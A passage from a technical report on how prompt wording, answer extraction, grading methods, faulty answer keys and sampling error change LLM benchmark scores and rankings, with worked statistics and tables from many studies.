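Seleznyov and colleagues tested ten prompt layouts out of at least 4,096 possible combinations of six components, each with between 4 and 16 possible values. For DOVE, Habba and colleagues changed delimiters, option labels, instruction wording and other features together, producing thousands of versions, and released more than 250 million prompts and model outputs. They also found questions that stay hard under every version. A model's failure on those questions is better evidence about its knowledge than a failure that disappears when the formatting changes.

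With that many runs, somebody has to separate the effect of the prompt from ordinary randomness. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of a model's marks into three parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between prompts for the same question + variance between runs of the same prompt

If a model answers one question ten times with each of two wordings, and is right nine times with one and three times with the other, its average accuracy is 0.6. The variance between wordings is 0.09, since each lies 0.3 from the average. The variance between runs is the mean of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. The total is 0.24, so wording accounts for three-eighths of the variation on this question and chance for the rest. *Brittlebench* treats its estimate of the prompt's share as an upper limit, because with only a few runs per wording, that share also includes chance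 differences between wordings.

### The case that the effect is modest

Many of the largest reported effects of prompt wording and layout come from small models or unusual prompts. Rankings change less between sensible prompts, and the best evidence for this comes from German public administration.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) rank 39 models in *MÖVE* on German-language tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. To check how much the prompts affected their ranking, they had 15 of the models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, summarise 850 EU legal documents under three prompts. The first was a bare instruction, the standard prompt added a role and some context, and the detailed prompt asked for four sections modelled on the official summaries. The score averages two automatic comparisons with the reference summary and an LLM judge's rating of factual correctness.

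More detail in the prompt helped a little. The mean score was 0.673 with the bare prompt, 0.681 with the standard one and 0.694 with the detailed one. For the median model, the gap between its best and worst prompt was 0.034, while the gap between the best and worst models was 0.242, about seven times as large.

To see whether the order held, Dalerci and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. With n models there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. If C pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and D pairs in opposite orders, then

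τ = (C − D) ÷ [n(n − 1) ÷ 2]

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so each value of tau converts into a number of swaps:

| Prompts compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs of models that swap, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare and standard | 0.695 | 16 |
| Standard and detailed | 0.581 | 22 |
| Bare and detailed | 0.771 | 12 |

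The mean is 0.683. Individual models moved by up to seven places, nearly all of them in the middle of the table, while the strong group and the weak group stayed apart under all three prompts. The bare and detailed prompts differ most in content but produce the most similar rankings. If models responded steadily to more detail, these two rankings should differ most, so some of the swapping is probably noise.

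Changing the prompt has a small effect on scores but can still reorder the middle of the ranking. The fifteen models' scores span 0.242, so the average gap between neighbours is about 0.017. The median model's score moves by 0.034 depending on the prompt, which is equivalent to about two places. The prompt therefore matters little for telling a good model from a poor one, but it does matter for deciding whether the sixth model is better than the eighth. Dalerci and colleagues draw the same conclusion and advise reading their ranking as broad tiers.

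By the same measure, the ranking in CitizenQuery-UK was less stable. Fourteen of 55 model pairs switched order between the rankings with and without examples, giving a tau of 0.49. Adding examples may be a bigger change than rewording an instruction, though the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

MÖVE checked the effect of the prompt on summaries, not on question answering. Dalerci and colleagues consider this a cautious choice, because summaries leave a model the most freedom and should therefore vary most with the prompt. That seems right for wording, but summaries have no answer options to reorder or letters to pick, so the check can't measure the effect of the features that caused the biggest swings in multiple-choice tests.

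Evidence also suggests that better models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance goes with lower variance. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) tested wording, template, number of examples and temperature on sets including MMLU and GPQA, a collection of expert-written science questions. Wording and the number of examples made a statistically significant difference only in some cases, which the paper attributes to robustness emerging as models get better at a task.

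Ceiling effects explain part of this. A model that scores 97% has little room to move, whatever the prompt, while one at 60% has plenty. A ranking on easy questions will therefore look stable partly because all the models score near the top, where the gaps between them are also smallest. There are exceptions. Su and colleagues saw no improvement with model size, and Grok 4 came third on the checkable sets in Medmarks despite its trouble with option order.

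### Whose prompt should a ranking use?

Since the prompt favours some models over others, a tester has to decide what counts as equal treatment. Medmarks gives every model the same prompt, which seems fairest. The resulting ranking measures how well each model performs with one wording that nobody adapted to it. This method takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but the tester still has to choose the wording, and a model whose training included similar prompts may have an advantage unrelated to medicine or law.

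Letting each developer supply a prompt removes that accident, but the ranking then also reflects how much effort each developer put into prompts. The nearest evidence concerns embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and sorting rather than answering questions. A popular public ranking of these models lets developers set their own instructions. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) wrote roughly 40 plausible prompts for each of 11 tasks and ran six models on all of them. Most of the models' published scores were above the median of their results across these prompts. They point out that this doesn't require bad intent, since a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development.

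They also calculated how far prompt choice could move the ranking. Giving a model its best prompts while the others kept their defaults moved one model from fifth to third. Giving a model its best prompts and the others their worst put any of the six first. A company comparing its new model with its rivals' could choose prompts this way because it controls every prompt, though no public ranking does.

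Tuning a prompt separately for each model comes closest to showing what the model can do, so it suits someone who will build a product on the model and write the prompt with care. It takes the most work and is easy to do badly. The tester needs labelled questions for tuning, kept apart from the test questions, and has to give each model the same number of tries. Khan and colleagues' role prompts met neither condition. Even when a tester meets both, the test is no longer strictly zero-shot in spirit, because solved questions have informed the prompt, as they did the instructions for FLAN.

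These rankings serve different purposes, so *State of What Art* proposes separate measures for people who develop models and people who build on them. For someone who will type questions into a chatbot in their own words, the average score over several ordinary prompts is probably the most relevant. Kytöniemi and colleagues had three people write five versions of every prompt for this purpose. The worst score also matters if a bad answer could do harm.

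NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard* publishes each model's average, minimum and maximum accuracy across its set-ups. It also reports a consistency rate, the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree. If a model answers A, A and C to three versions of a question, one of the three pairs agrees, so its consistency on that question is one-third. The rate falls when a model gets different questions right in each set-up, even if its accuracy stays the same.

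A tester who already repeats each question to vary the order of the options, as in Medmarks, could also test several prompts without generating extra answers, by changing the wording on each run. But a difference between runs could then come from either the order or the wording, and three runs are too few to tell which.

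## How do the reference answers and the grader change the scores?

Like prompt changes, mistakes in extracting or grading answers alter a ranking only when they lower some models' scores more than others'.

### Finding the answer in the reply

The lenient extraction rule in Medmarks probably helped smaller models and models with medical training the most, since Warner and colleagues found that these were the most likely to ignore formatting instructions. A strict rule would therefore have lowered the scores of medically trained models in particular, in a ranking meant partly to show whether medical training helps. Under the lenient rule it does seem to help, as MedGemma 27B has a win rate of 0.502, against 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose model it is based on.

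The program first strips leftover reasoning text from each reply and standardizes capitalization, punctuation and spacing. It then checks whether the reply is only an option letter. If not, it looks for a letter followed by the option's text, and then for a letter close to a phrase such as "the answer is". If it finds none of these, it searches the end of the reply for a letter, skipping negated ones such as "not C". If that also fails, it looks for the exact text of an option in the first or last sentence.

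A loose rule can also give marks to wrong answers. The answer to the Cancun question is A, so a program that takes the first capital letter would give full marks to any reply that opens with "A 27-year-old man". Warner and colleagues expect that a model trained against their program might find gaps they haven't thought of.

Formatting lowers some models' scores much more than others'. Among the medical calculations that models passed without tools but failed with them, unreadable final answers caused 43% of Ministral 3 14B Reasoning's 236 failures and 34% of Hermes 4 70B's 278 failures, but none of GPT-5.1's or Gemini 3 Pro Preview's.

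### Marking a choice in other ways

Even when answers are extracted perfectly, a multiple-choice test can be scored in ways other than giving one mark for the right option and none for a wrong one. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies six other scoring methods from education research to 31 models, using questions from MMLU, ARC (school science) and SuperGPQA (graduate level).

Under negative marking, a model may decline to answer, and a wrong answer loses 1 ÷ (n − 1) marks, where n is the number of options, so a blind guess earns zero on average. In elimination scoring, the model rules out options and earns the fraction of wrong options it removed, or nothing if it removed the right one. A variant adds 1 ÷ (n − 1) marks for each wrong option removed and subtracts a full mark for removing the right one. In "answer until correct" scoring, the model gets feedback when it is wrong and can try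 again for fewer marks. With four options, the first to fourth tries earn 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

The last two schemes score confidence. In one, the model spreads probabilities over the options. In the other, it picks a confidence level from 1 to 3. A right answer gains one, two or three marks at levels 1, 2 and 3, and a wrong answer loses zero, two or six. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average marks at the three levels are p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6. Level 2 gives a higher average than level 1 only when p is above two-thirds, and level 3 gives a higher average than level 2 only when p is above 0.8.

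The scoring scheme can change how models rank, as two hypothetical models illustrate. On four-option questions, model X can identify the correct answer half the time and has no information about the rest. Model Y can always rule out two wrong options but can't distinguish between the other two.

| Scheme | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Negative marking | 0.50 | 0.33 |
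| Elimination with a penalty | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Answer until correct | 0.75 | 0.83 |

X ranks first on plain accuracy because that measure gives no credit for ruling out two wrong options. Negative marking lowers both scores but doesn't change their order.

The real results follow the same pattern. Rankings under negative marking and confidence levels stayed close to the ranking by accuracy. Rankings under probabilities, answer until correct and both kinds of elimination differed from it more than the ranking under a reworded ordinary prompt did. The reworded prompt is the comparison because each scheme needs its own instructions, which could reorder the models by themselves.

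The answer-until-correct scheme often produced the ranking closest to that of LLM Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies. It also takes the most computation, since it needs several turns per question. Arena votes are weak evidence about medicine or law, but partial credit is useful in those fields because a doctor is better off with two possible diagnoses from a model than with one confident wrong one.

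### Overlap scores for open answers

Open-ended questions have no answer options to match against, so the grader has to decide how close the reply is to the reference answer. The strictest method, exact match, accepts a reply only if it is identical to the reference, ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation. Containment accepts any reply that includes the reference.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reply has A words, the reference has R words and they share S, then

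precision = S ÷ A, recall = S ÷ R, and F1 = 2S ÷ (A + R)

ROUGE is a family of scores that researchers first used to evaluate summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. In the three cases below, the reference is the answer from the answer key and the reply is what a model might write.

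| Reference | Reply | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| metformin | Metformin, unless kidney function is severely reduced | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 500 mg twice daily | 850 mg twice daily | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| stop aspirin and start warfarin | stop warfarin and start aspirin | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The metformin reply gives the right answer and a sensible warning, but its token F1 is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 because only one of its seven words matches the reference. The second reply gives the wrong dose and scores 0.75, because three of its four words match. The third reverses the treatment and gets a perfect score, because token F1 ignores word order. Containment grades all three correctly, but it would also accept "anything except metformin".

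BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model turns each word or word piece into a list of numbers, and the program matches each one with the most similar one in the other text:

precision = average over the reply's tokens of the best similarity to any reference token

recall = average over the reference's tokens of the best similarity to any reply token

BERTScore is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. It can give credit for a synonym, which ROUGE can't. Confusing a dose of 500 with one of 850 would probably not lower the score much, since the two numbers appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings.

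These scores can rank the same models very differently. Banerjee (2025), in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, ran ten models zero-shot on questions from three technical help forums, with each question's accepted answer as the reference. The models are now old, but the comparison of metrics still holds. On ServerFault, a forum for system administrators, the small model Phi (1.5 billion weights) ranked first by ROUGE-L and eighth by BERTScore, while Flan-T5 XXL ranked ninth by ROUGE-L and second by BERTScore. Of the 45 pairs of models, 16 swap order between the two metrics, a larger share than for any change of prompt in the German test of 15 models, where at most 22 of 105 pairs swapped.

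Banerjee also warns that a low score may reflect a poor reference, because a forum's accepted answer is only what one person found helpful.

### How well do the scores agree with experts?

An LLM judge is given the question, the reference and the reply, and can recognise that "chlamydial urethritis" and "*Chlamydia trachomatis*" indicate the same diagnosis even though they share no whole word.

In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) compared judges and overlap scores with 16,041 judgments by doctors and other medical experts, who assessed replies to medical questions in English and Chinese. The table gives each grader's average correlation with the experts' overall rating on the three English sets, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The figure in brackets is the share of comparisons between two systems in which the grader agreed with the experts on the winner or on a tie.

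| Grader | Skin conditions | Consumer health | Wound care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.41 (62%) | 0.43 (64%) | 0.37 (64%) |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.38 (58%) | 0.39 (65%) | 0.38 (59%) |
| BERTScore | 0.35 (57%) | 0.40 (29%) | 0.20 (46%) |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 (49%) | 0.16 (25%) | 0.15 (44%) |

The judges did best overall, but the correlations are modest, and a judge that picks the right winner in about 60% of comparisons needs many questions to produce a reliable ranking. BERTScore nearly matches the judges on correlation in two of the sets, but on one of them, consumer health, it picks the right winner in only 29% of comparisons. The tie rule may partly explain this low figure, since Yim and colleagues counted any difference below 0.05 as a tie and BERTScore values are close together.

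On a Chinese set of patient questions with one reference answer each, BERTScore correlated more strongly with the expert ratings than any of the judges did (0.36 against at most 0.30). The experts rated how well a reply agreed with the reference, which is closer to what BERTScore measures.

Medical questions often have several good answers, so one reference is rarely enough. MORQA's test questions on wounds have three expert answers each, and those on skin conditions have about nine. With exact match, adding references gives a correct reply more chances to match and never lowers its score.

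For scores like BERTScore, the tester must use either the best match or the average over all references. This choice changed BERTScore's correlations on the English sets by at most 0.02. It mattered more for BLEURT, a trained similarity score, whose correlation on wound care was 0.26 with the best match and 0.20 with the average. Yim and colleagues attribute part of the judges' advantage to coping better with references that differ from one another.

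Choosing a judge model requires its own testing. Warner and colleagues had candidate judges score the same replies, then asked people to choose between the verdicts without knowing which model had given each one, focusing on the replies where the judges disagreed most. Gemini 3 Flash did well at verdicts, but its numerical ratings were far too generous, so they used Grok 4.1 Fast for ratings instead. GPT-5 mini was the other judge on nearly every set.

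### What happens when the reference list is incomplete

Incomplete references can lower scores a great deal. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check 141 answers to general-knowledge questions, written by two models, and found 115 right and 26 wrong, a true accuracy of 82%. Exact match rejected 48 of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, for a measured accuracy of 48%. Containment rejected 19 right answers and accepted two wrong ones, for a measured accuracy of 70%. Right answers were rejected because of paraphrases, gaps in the reference lists and references that were partly wrong.

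They then sampled 998 answers from EVOUNA, a public dataset of answers by five systems, and had people label 400 of them by looking up the facts. They estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marks as incorrect are factually right, while only about 4% of those it marks as correct are wrong. So a reference match is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

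The formula for a correct mark earlier in this report left out wrong answers that the grader accepts. With p as a model's true accuracy, s as the average mark lost on a right answer and l as the average mark given to a wrong one,

measured score = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)l

If two models have the same s and l, the gap between their measured scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − s − l. The gap shrinks, but the models stay in the same order. The last column below shows this calculation for Feng and colleagues' figures.

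| Grader | Mark lost on right answers | Mark given to wrong answers | Measured size of a true ten-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 1.7 points |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 2.7 points |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 6.6 points |
| LLM judge (right or wrong) | 0.198 | 0.027 | 7.8 points |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 8.5 points |

Feng and colleagues propose a grader called FactForm. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone and condenses the results into a short note. A judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the form into a score. A reply that matches a reference earns full marks unless it also makes a false statement about the thing asked. If the reply gives a different answer, the judge checks it against the note and uses its own knowledge only when the note doesn't cover the answer. Replies that match a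 reference only partly, or are vaguer than it, get intermediate scores.

FactForm's gain comes from accepting more right answers. It also gives wrong answers more credit than the simple judge does (0.073 against 0.027), so a tester who mainly wants to avoid crediting wrong answers might still prefer the judge. The questions covered general knowledge that is well documented on Wikipedia, so it is unclear whether the method would work for drug interactions or French case law.

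The assumption that s is the same for every model often fails. Exact match might accept 58% of the right answers from a model that writes full sentences, as it did among the 141 checked answers, but 90% of those from a model that writes bare names. If the first model's true accuracy were 80% and the second's were 70%, the first would score 46.4% and the second 63.0%.

Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal when comparing ways of stating confidence rather than models. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the mark of 0 or 1, where lower is better. The adjusted confidence values they had selected scored 0.239 better than the models' own stated confidence under exact-match marking, but 0.103 worse when humans marked the same answers. Exact match had marked so many right answers wrong that lowering confidence improved the score. On a new batch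 of questions, the adjusted values were only 0.017 worse by human marks, a difference that chance could explain.

### When the judge overrules the reference

A judge with knowledge of the subject may not follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by replacing correct references with wrong ones. Each question had one reply that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. A judge that follows its instructions should accept whichever reply matches the reference it is given.

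On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were 98.5% correct with the original references and 49.8% correct when each reference was replaced with a random answer of the same type. Half of the replies should pass, so a judge that rejected everything would be 50% correct. The breakdown is consistent with GPT-4o rejecting almost everything, since the judges' accuracy fell most on replies that matched the replacement reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

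Larger models were not reliably better at this. Qwen3 30B fell to 49.3%, but the version that reasons before answering fell only to 85.2%. Asking a judge to reason step by step, showing it examples and giving it more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

When Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer to the question, the drop in accuracy nearly disappeared. The judges were therefore not simply bad at comparing texts, since they followed a reference they agreed with.

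Whether a judge should follow the reference over its own knowledge depends on the reference. Someone testing a model on a company's internal rules, or on a law that changed last month, needs a judge that accepts the reference even when it contradicts the judge's training. But if the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it repeats the error, while one that relies on its training may give the right mark. Warner and colleagues noticed that some new judges can correct poor references from their own knowledge, which they call both a benefit and an issue. Under their instructions for marking CareQA exam questions, the judge should assume that the reference is correct but often incomplete, though it may also mark a claim as a critical error based on the standard knowledge of the field.

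If a grader sometimes overrides the reference answer with its own, the score is hard to interpret, because some marks reflect agreement with the reference and others reflect agreement with the grader. A reader of the ranking can't tell which are which.

### Wrong answer keys

Multiple-choice tests need no judge, but they still depend on the answer key and on questions that make sense. A practising physician reviewed samples from four of the sets in Medmarks and found many questions that nobody could answer as written. One MedQA question asks about a woman's nails and refers to a photograph that the dataset doesn't include. One MedMCQA question asks for the right blade angle for cleaning teeth but gives only the letters A, B, C and D as options. A model can answer such questions correctly only by guessing or by having seen them before.

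As models improve, wrong reference answers account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong and a model answers 96% of the questions correctly, about 4% of its answers are real errors and nearly another 4% are correct but marked wrong. About half of its apparent mistakes are therefore errors in the reference answers.

Even a carefully built test can contain ambiguous questions. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists and gave them to AI agents that could run code and, in one version of the test, search the web. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. With 50 problems, one faulty question moves a score by two percentage points.

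Chandra and colleagues tried to keep the grader from affecting the scores. Physicists can write one formula in many equivalent ways, and an LLM judge makes errors when comparing them. Chandra's team therefore supplied a value for every quantity and asked for a number. For example, they added a particle mass, a speed and a refractive index to a question about how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light. An automated check of the answers after the final runs still found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, and the answer key had to allow for the conventions the agents had chosen.

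### Does correcting the key change the ranking?

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics test sets and then rescored three leading models. The physicists separated the model's errors from grading errors and defects in the question or answer key. On the three sets drawn from public exercises and exams, only 4 of the 152 apparent errors they audited were the model's. One grader had given zero to P ÷ (3√6) because the answer key listed the same quantity as √6 P ÷ 18.

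These are the models' average accuracies in percent before and after the corrections, over four attempts per question in nearly every case:

| Test set | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5 → 90.2 | 46.5 → 89.9 | 39.5 → 87.6 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0 → 92.1 | 86.5 → 90.9 | 78.3 → 87.8 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0 → 94.6 | 11.3 → 87.8 | 7.5 → 84.8 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3 → 78.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 | 47.0 → 75.7 |
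| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0 → 87.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 | 53.5 → 85.2 |
| CritPt | 32.3 → 87.5 | 17.7 → 54.6 | 28.6 → 78.2 |

GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last to first on PHYBench and from second to first on UGPhysics. The ranking on the other four sets stayed the same, although the scores rose substantially.

The two reversals are weaker than they look. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol's final lead over Gemini is 0.3 points on 87 questions. On both sets, and on two of the others, the auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and they dropped the flawed ones. This removed questions that had counted against GPT-5.6-Sol but kept those on which only its rivals lost marks because of a faulty key. The grader also changed. On CMT-Benchmark, the models' order stayed the same. Ansari and colleagues used the same grader before and after the repairs and kept 49 of the 50 questions, so nearly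 all of the change in scores comes from the repairs.

Correcting the reference answers can change a ranking much more. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD, a test of turning plain questions into database queries, and rescored 16 systems. Their ranks changed by five places on average and by up to nine in either direction. Two of the original top systems fell.

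By contrast, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that correcting the labels of an image-recognition test left model rankings mostly unchanged. The test was made up of images that earlier models had failed on. After the correction, the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, and about half of its original errors turned out to be on images with no correct label. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.90, which means that only about 5% of pairs of models changed order.

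The difference between these results is probably largely due to the models compared. A list of 103 models includes many whose scores are far apart, and no plausible correction to the answer key will reorder those. Models with similar scores near the top of a public ranking can change places over a few questions. The type of error also matters, because an error in the key that any good model would avoid lowers all the good models' scores equally, while one that follows a common misreading raises the scores of models that make the same misreading.

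Testers can look for wrong answer keys without rechecking every question. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's characteristics from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, its key may be wrong. Of the questions that the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of taste, against 3% of the rest. Some of the errors came from older datasets that later ones had copied without checking. One model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, against 38% for similar models, quite possibly because it had seen the key.

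### References that a model wrote

Because expert references are expensive, many datasets now use references generated by a language model, as the British public-services test did. These references may favour models from the same family as the one that generated them.

The effect could come from shared style or shared false beliefs. Related models may use similar phrasing and choose the same details, which directly raises any overlap score. In the swapped-reference test, judges almost always graded by a wrong reference when it matched their own wrong answer. If one model writes a false reference and a related model grades the replies, neither is likely to catch the error, and a third related model that repeats it gets credit.

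Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, offer evidence that model-written references are useful on the whole. They asked 11 weaker judges to choose between two replies. The judges agreed with human choices 73.7% of the time without a reference, and 79.1% with a reference from GPT-4o and explicit instructions on how to use it. None of the judges came from OpenAI. If the references had mainly rewarded replies that sounded like GPT-4o, agreement should not have risen this much, unless people also like that style.

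Their instructions might favour replies as long as GPT-4o's own, because they tell the judge to mark down content that goes beyond the reference. Shi and colleagues also tried asking the judge only which reply was more similar to the reference. This was slightly less accurate, at 77.7%, than asking it to judge quality against the reference.

Neither result settles the question, because the study did not compare how models from different families fared. A direct test would have models from different families write references for the same questions, then check whether each family ranks higher when graded against its own references. Until someone does this for a given dataset, a narrow lead deserves some suspicion if the leading model is from the same family as the model that wrote the references.

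### One set of models, two kinds of grading

In Medmarks, a model's rank can differ widely between the question sets with checkable answers and those scored by judges. Among the 12 models the table ranks on both halves, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable sets and eighth on the judged ones.

| Model | Place on checkable sets | Place on judged sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 8 |
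| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 6 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 | 7 | 3 |
| gpt-oss 120b (high effort) | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 9 | 11 |
| Baichuan M2 | 10 | 7 |
| gpt-oss 20b (high effort) | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12 | 12 |

Of the 66 pairs, 20 swap order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.39, lower than for any two prompts in the German test.

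The grader is only one possible cause, because the tasks differ too. The checkable half consists mostly of exam questions and calculations. The judged half includes health conversations, clinical notes and treatment plans, and a model that excels at exams may write mediocre notes.

The pattern gives some support to the idea that judge models give higher scores to models from their own company. GPT-5 mini judged nearly all the open-ended sets, and none of the four OpenAI models did worse there than on the checkable sets. OpenAI also created HealthBench, one of the judged sets. But both Baichuan models rose on the open-ended sets, though they have no connection to OpenAI or Google, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell although Gemini 3 Flash was the second judge on most sets. Four different models acting as judges also ranked the entries in the Brazilian judicial exam almost identically, so the choice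 of judge may matter little when there is a detailed marking scheme.

Separating the two causes would require questions that exist in both multiple-choice and open form. CareQA has a part in each form, both based on healthcare exams, so a tester could compare a model's rank on the two. A lower rank on the open part could still reflect the loss of the options, the change of grader, or both. To isolate the grader's effect, physicians could mark a few hundred of the same open replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Gemini's replies are the obvious ones to start with.

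## When is a difference between two models real?

Even with a perfect prompt and a perfect grader, a model's score would depend on which questions are in the test. MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions, and the same model would score slightly higher or lower on another 1,273 of the same kind. This variation, called sampling error, shrinks as a test gets longer, but systematic grading error does not.

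### The margin of error on one score

If a model gets a share p of n questions right, and the questions are independent of one another, then

standard error = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

The standard error for a model that scores 80% on the 1,273 questions of MedQA is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,273), or 1.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the score is 80% plus or minus 2.2 points. On the 100 questions of M-ARC, the same score would be 80% plus or minus 7.8 points.

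The simple formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in groups, because a model that misreads a passage may miss every question about it. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared it with a formula that allows for groups. Allowing for groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which repeats each arithmetic problem in several languages. The same correction matters for medical or legal tests with several questions about one patient or statute.

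### Two models on the same questions

Suppose models A and B both take the MedQA test. Both answer 944 questions correctly and both get 179 wrong. Only A is right on 90, and only B is right on 60. A therefore scores 81.2% and B 78.9%, a gap of 30 questions, or 2.4 percentage points.

If A and B had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would combine the errors of both scores and come to 1.6 points. The z value, which is the gap divided by its standard error, would be about 1.5. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 14% of the time, so most researchers would not call it significant.

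But A and B answered the same questions, and McNemar's test makes use of that. It looks only at the 150 questions on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split as uneven as 90 to 60 would be rare:

z = (90 − 60) ÷ √(90 + 60) = 2.4

Equally good models would produce a split this uneven only about 1.4% of the time.

Pairing helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. The separate-samples calculation allows for the chance that A got an easier set than B, which can't have happened here. In general,

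variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

and the covariance is large when the models succeed and fail together. Two models with these scores and unrelated mistakes would disagree on about 407 questions, not 150. Dividing 30 by √407 gives 1.5 again, the same z as for separate samples.

Overlapping error bars are a poor guide to whether two models differ. The 95% intervals for A (79.1% to 83.4%) and B (76.6% to 81.1%) overlap, yet the paired test detects a difference between the models.

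### How small a gap can a test detect?

The smallest gap that a paired test will probably detect depends on how often the models disagree as well as on the number of questions. With d as the share of questions on which they disagree, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the approximation

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(d ÷ n)

Here "detectable" means that a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of finding a true gap of that size. For A and B, the formula gives a detectable gap of 2.7 points. Their observed gap of 2.4 points was still significant, because the formula is for planning a test, not a threshold for significance. If the true gap were 2.4 points, about three in ten tests of this length would miss it. "No significant difference" on a short test is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal.

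Small benchmarks often can't rank the top models. On *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 questions, the five top systems disagree on only 3.6% of questions. At a stricter 1% significance level, the smallest gap it can detect is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8 points. On *DRBENCHER* (2026), which tests whether models can look up facts and calculate with them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4% on 268 questions, a difference of about five questions. If the two models were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur with probability 0.243 under McNemar's test. Both were clearly ahead of GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%.

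Miller suggests at least 1,000 independent questions for a new test. In his example, detecting a three-point gap between two models takes 969 questions, assuming the difference between their scores has a variance of 1/9 per question.

Rankings usually report each model's accuracy but not how often two models disagree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares more than 100,000 pairs of models and finds that, on most tests, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score, so readers can estimate whether a gap is significant without knowing the number of disagreements. For models near 80% on MedQA, a gap has to exceed about 2.2 points to be significant.

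### Running the same model again

Most models produce somewhat different answers each time, so part of a gap can come from the luck of a single run. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for these calculations, warns that a model can differ from itself across two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. As in the *Brittlebench* split of variance, some of the noise comes from the questions and some from rerunning the model. Repeating the test and averaging each question's marks reduces only the part from reruns. Wang found that in paired comparisons this part is usually the larger one, so the gain can be big. These are his figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models at about 50% accuracy:

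| Method | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, one run | 11 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

Running a model on the same questions more than once reduces the variance of its score, but the gain levels off. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two runs then cut the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The scores have to be averaged by question before the standard error is calculated. Treating three runs of 1,270 MedQA questions as 3,810 separate questions would make the error look too small.

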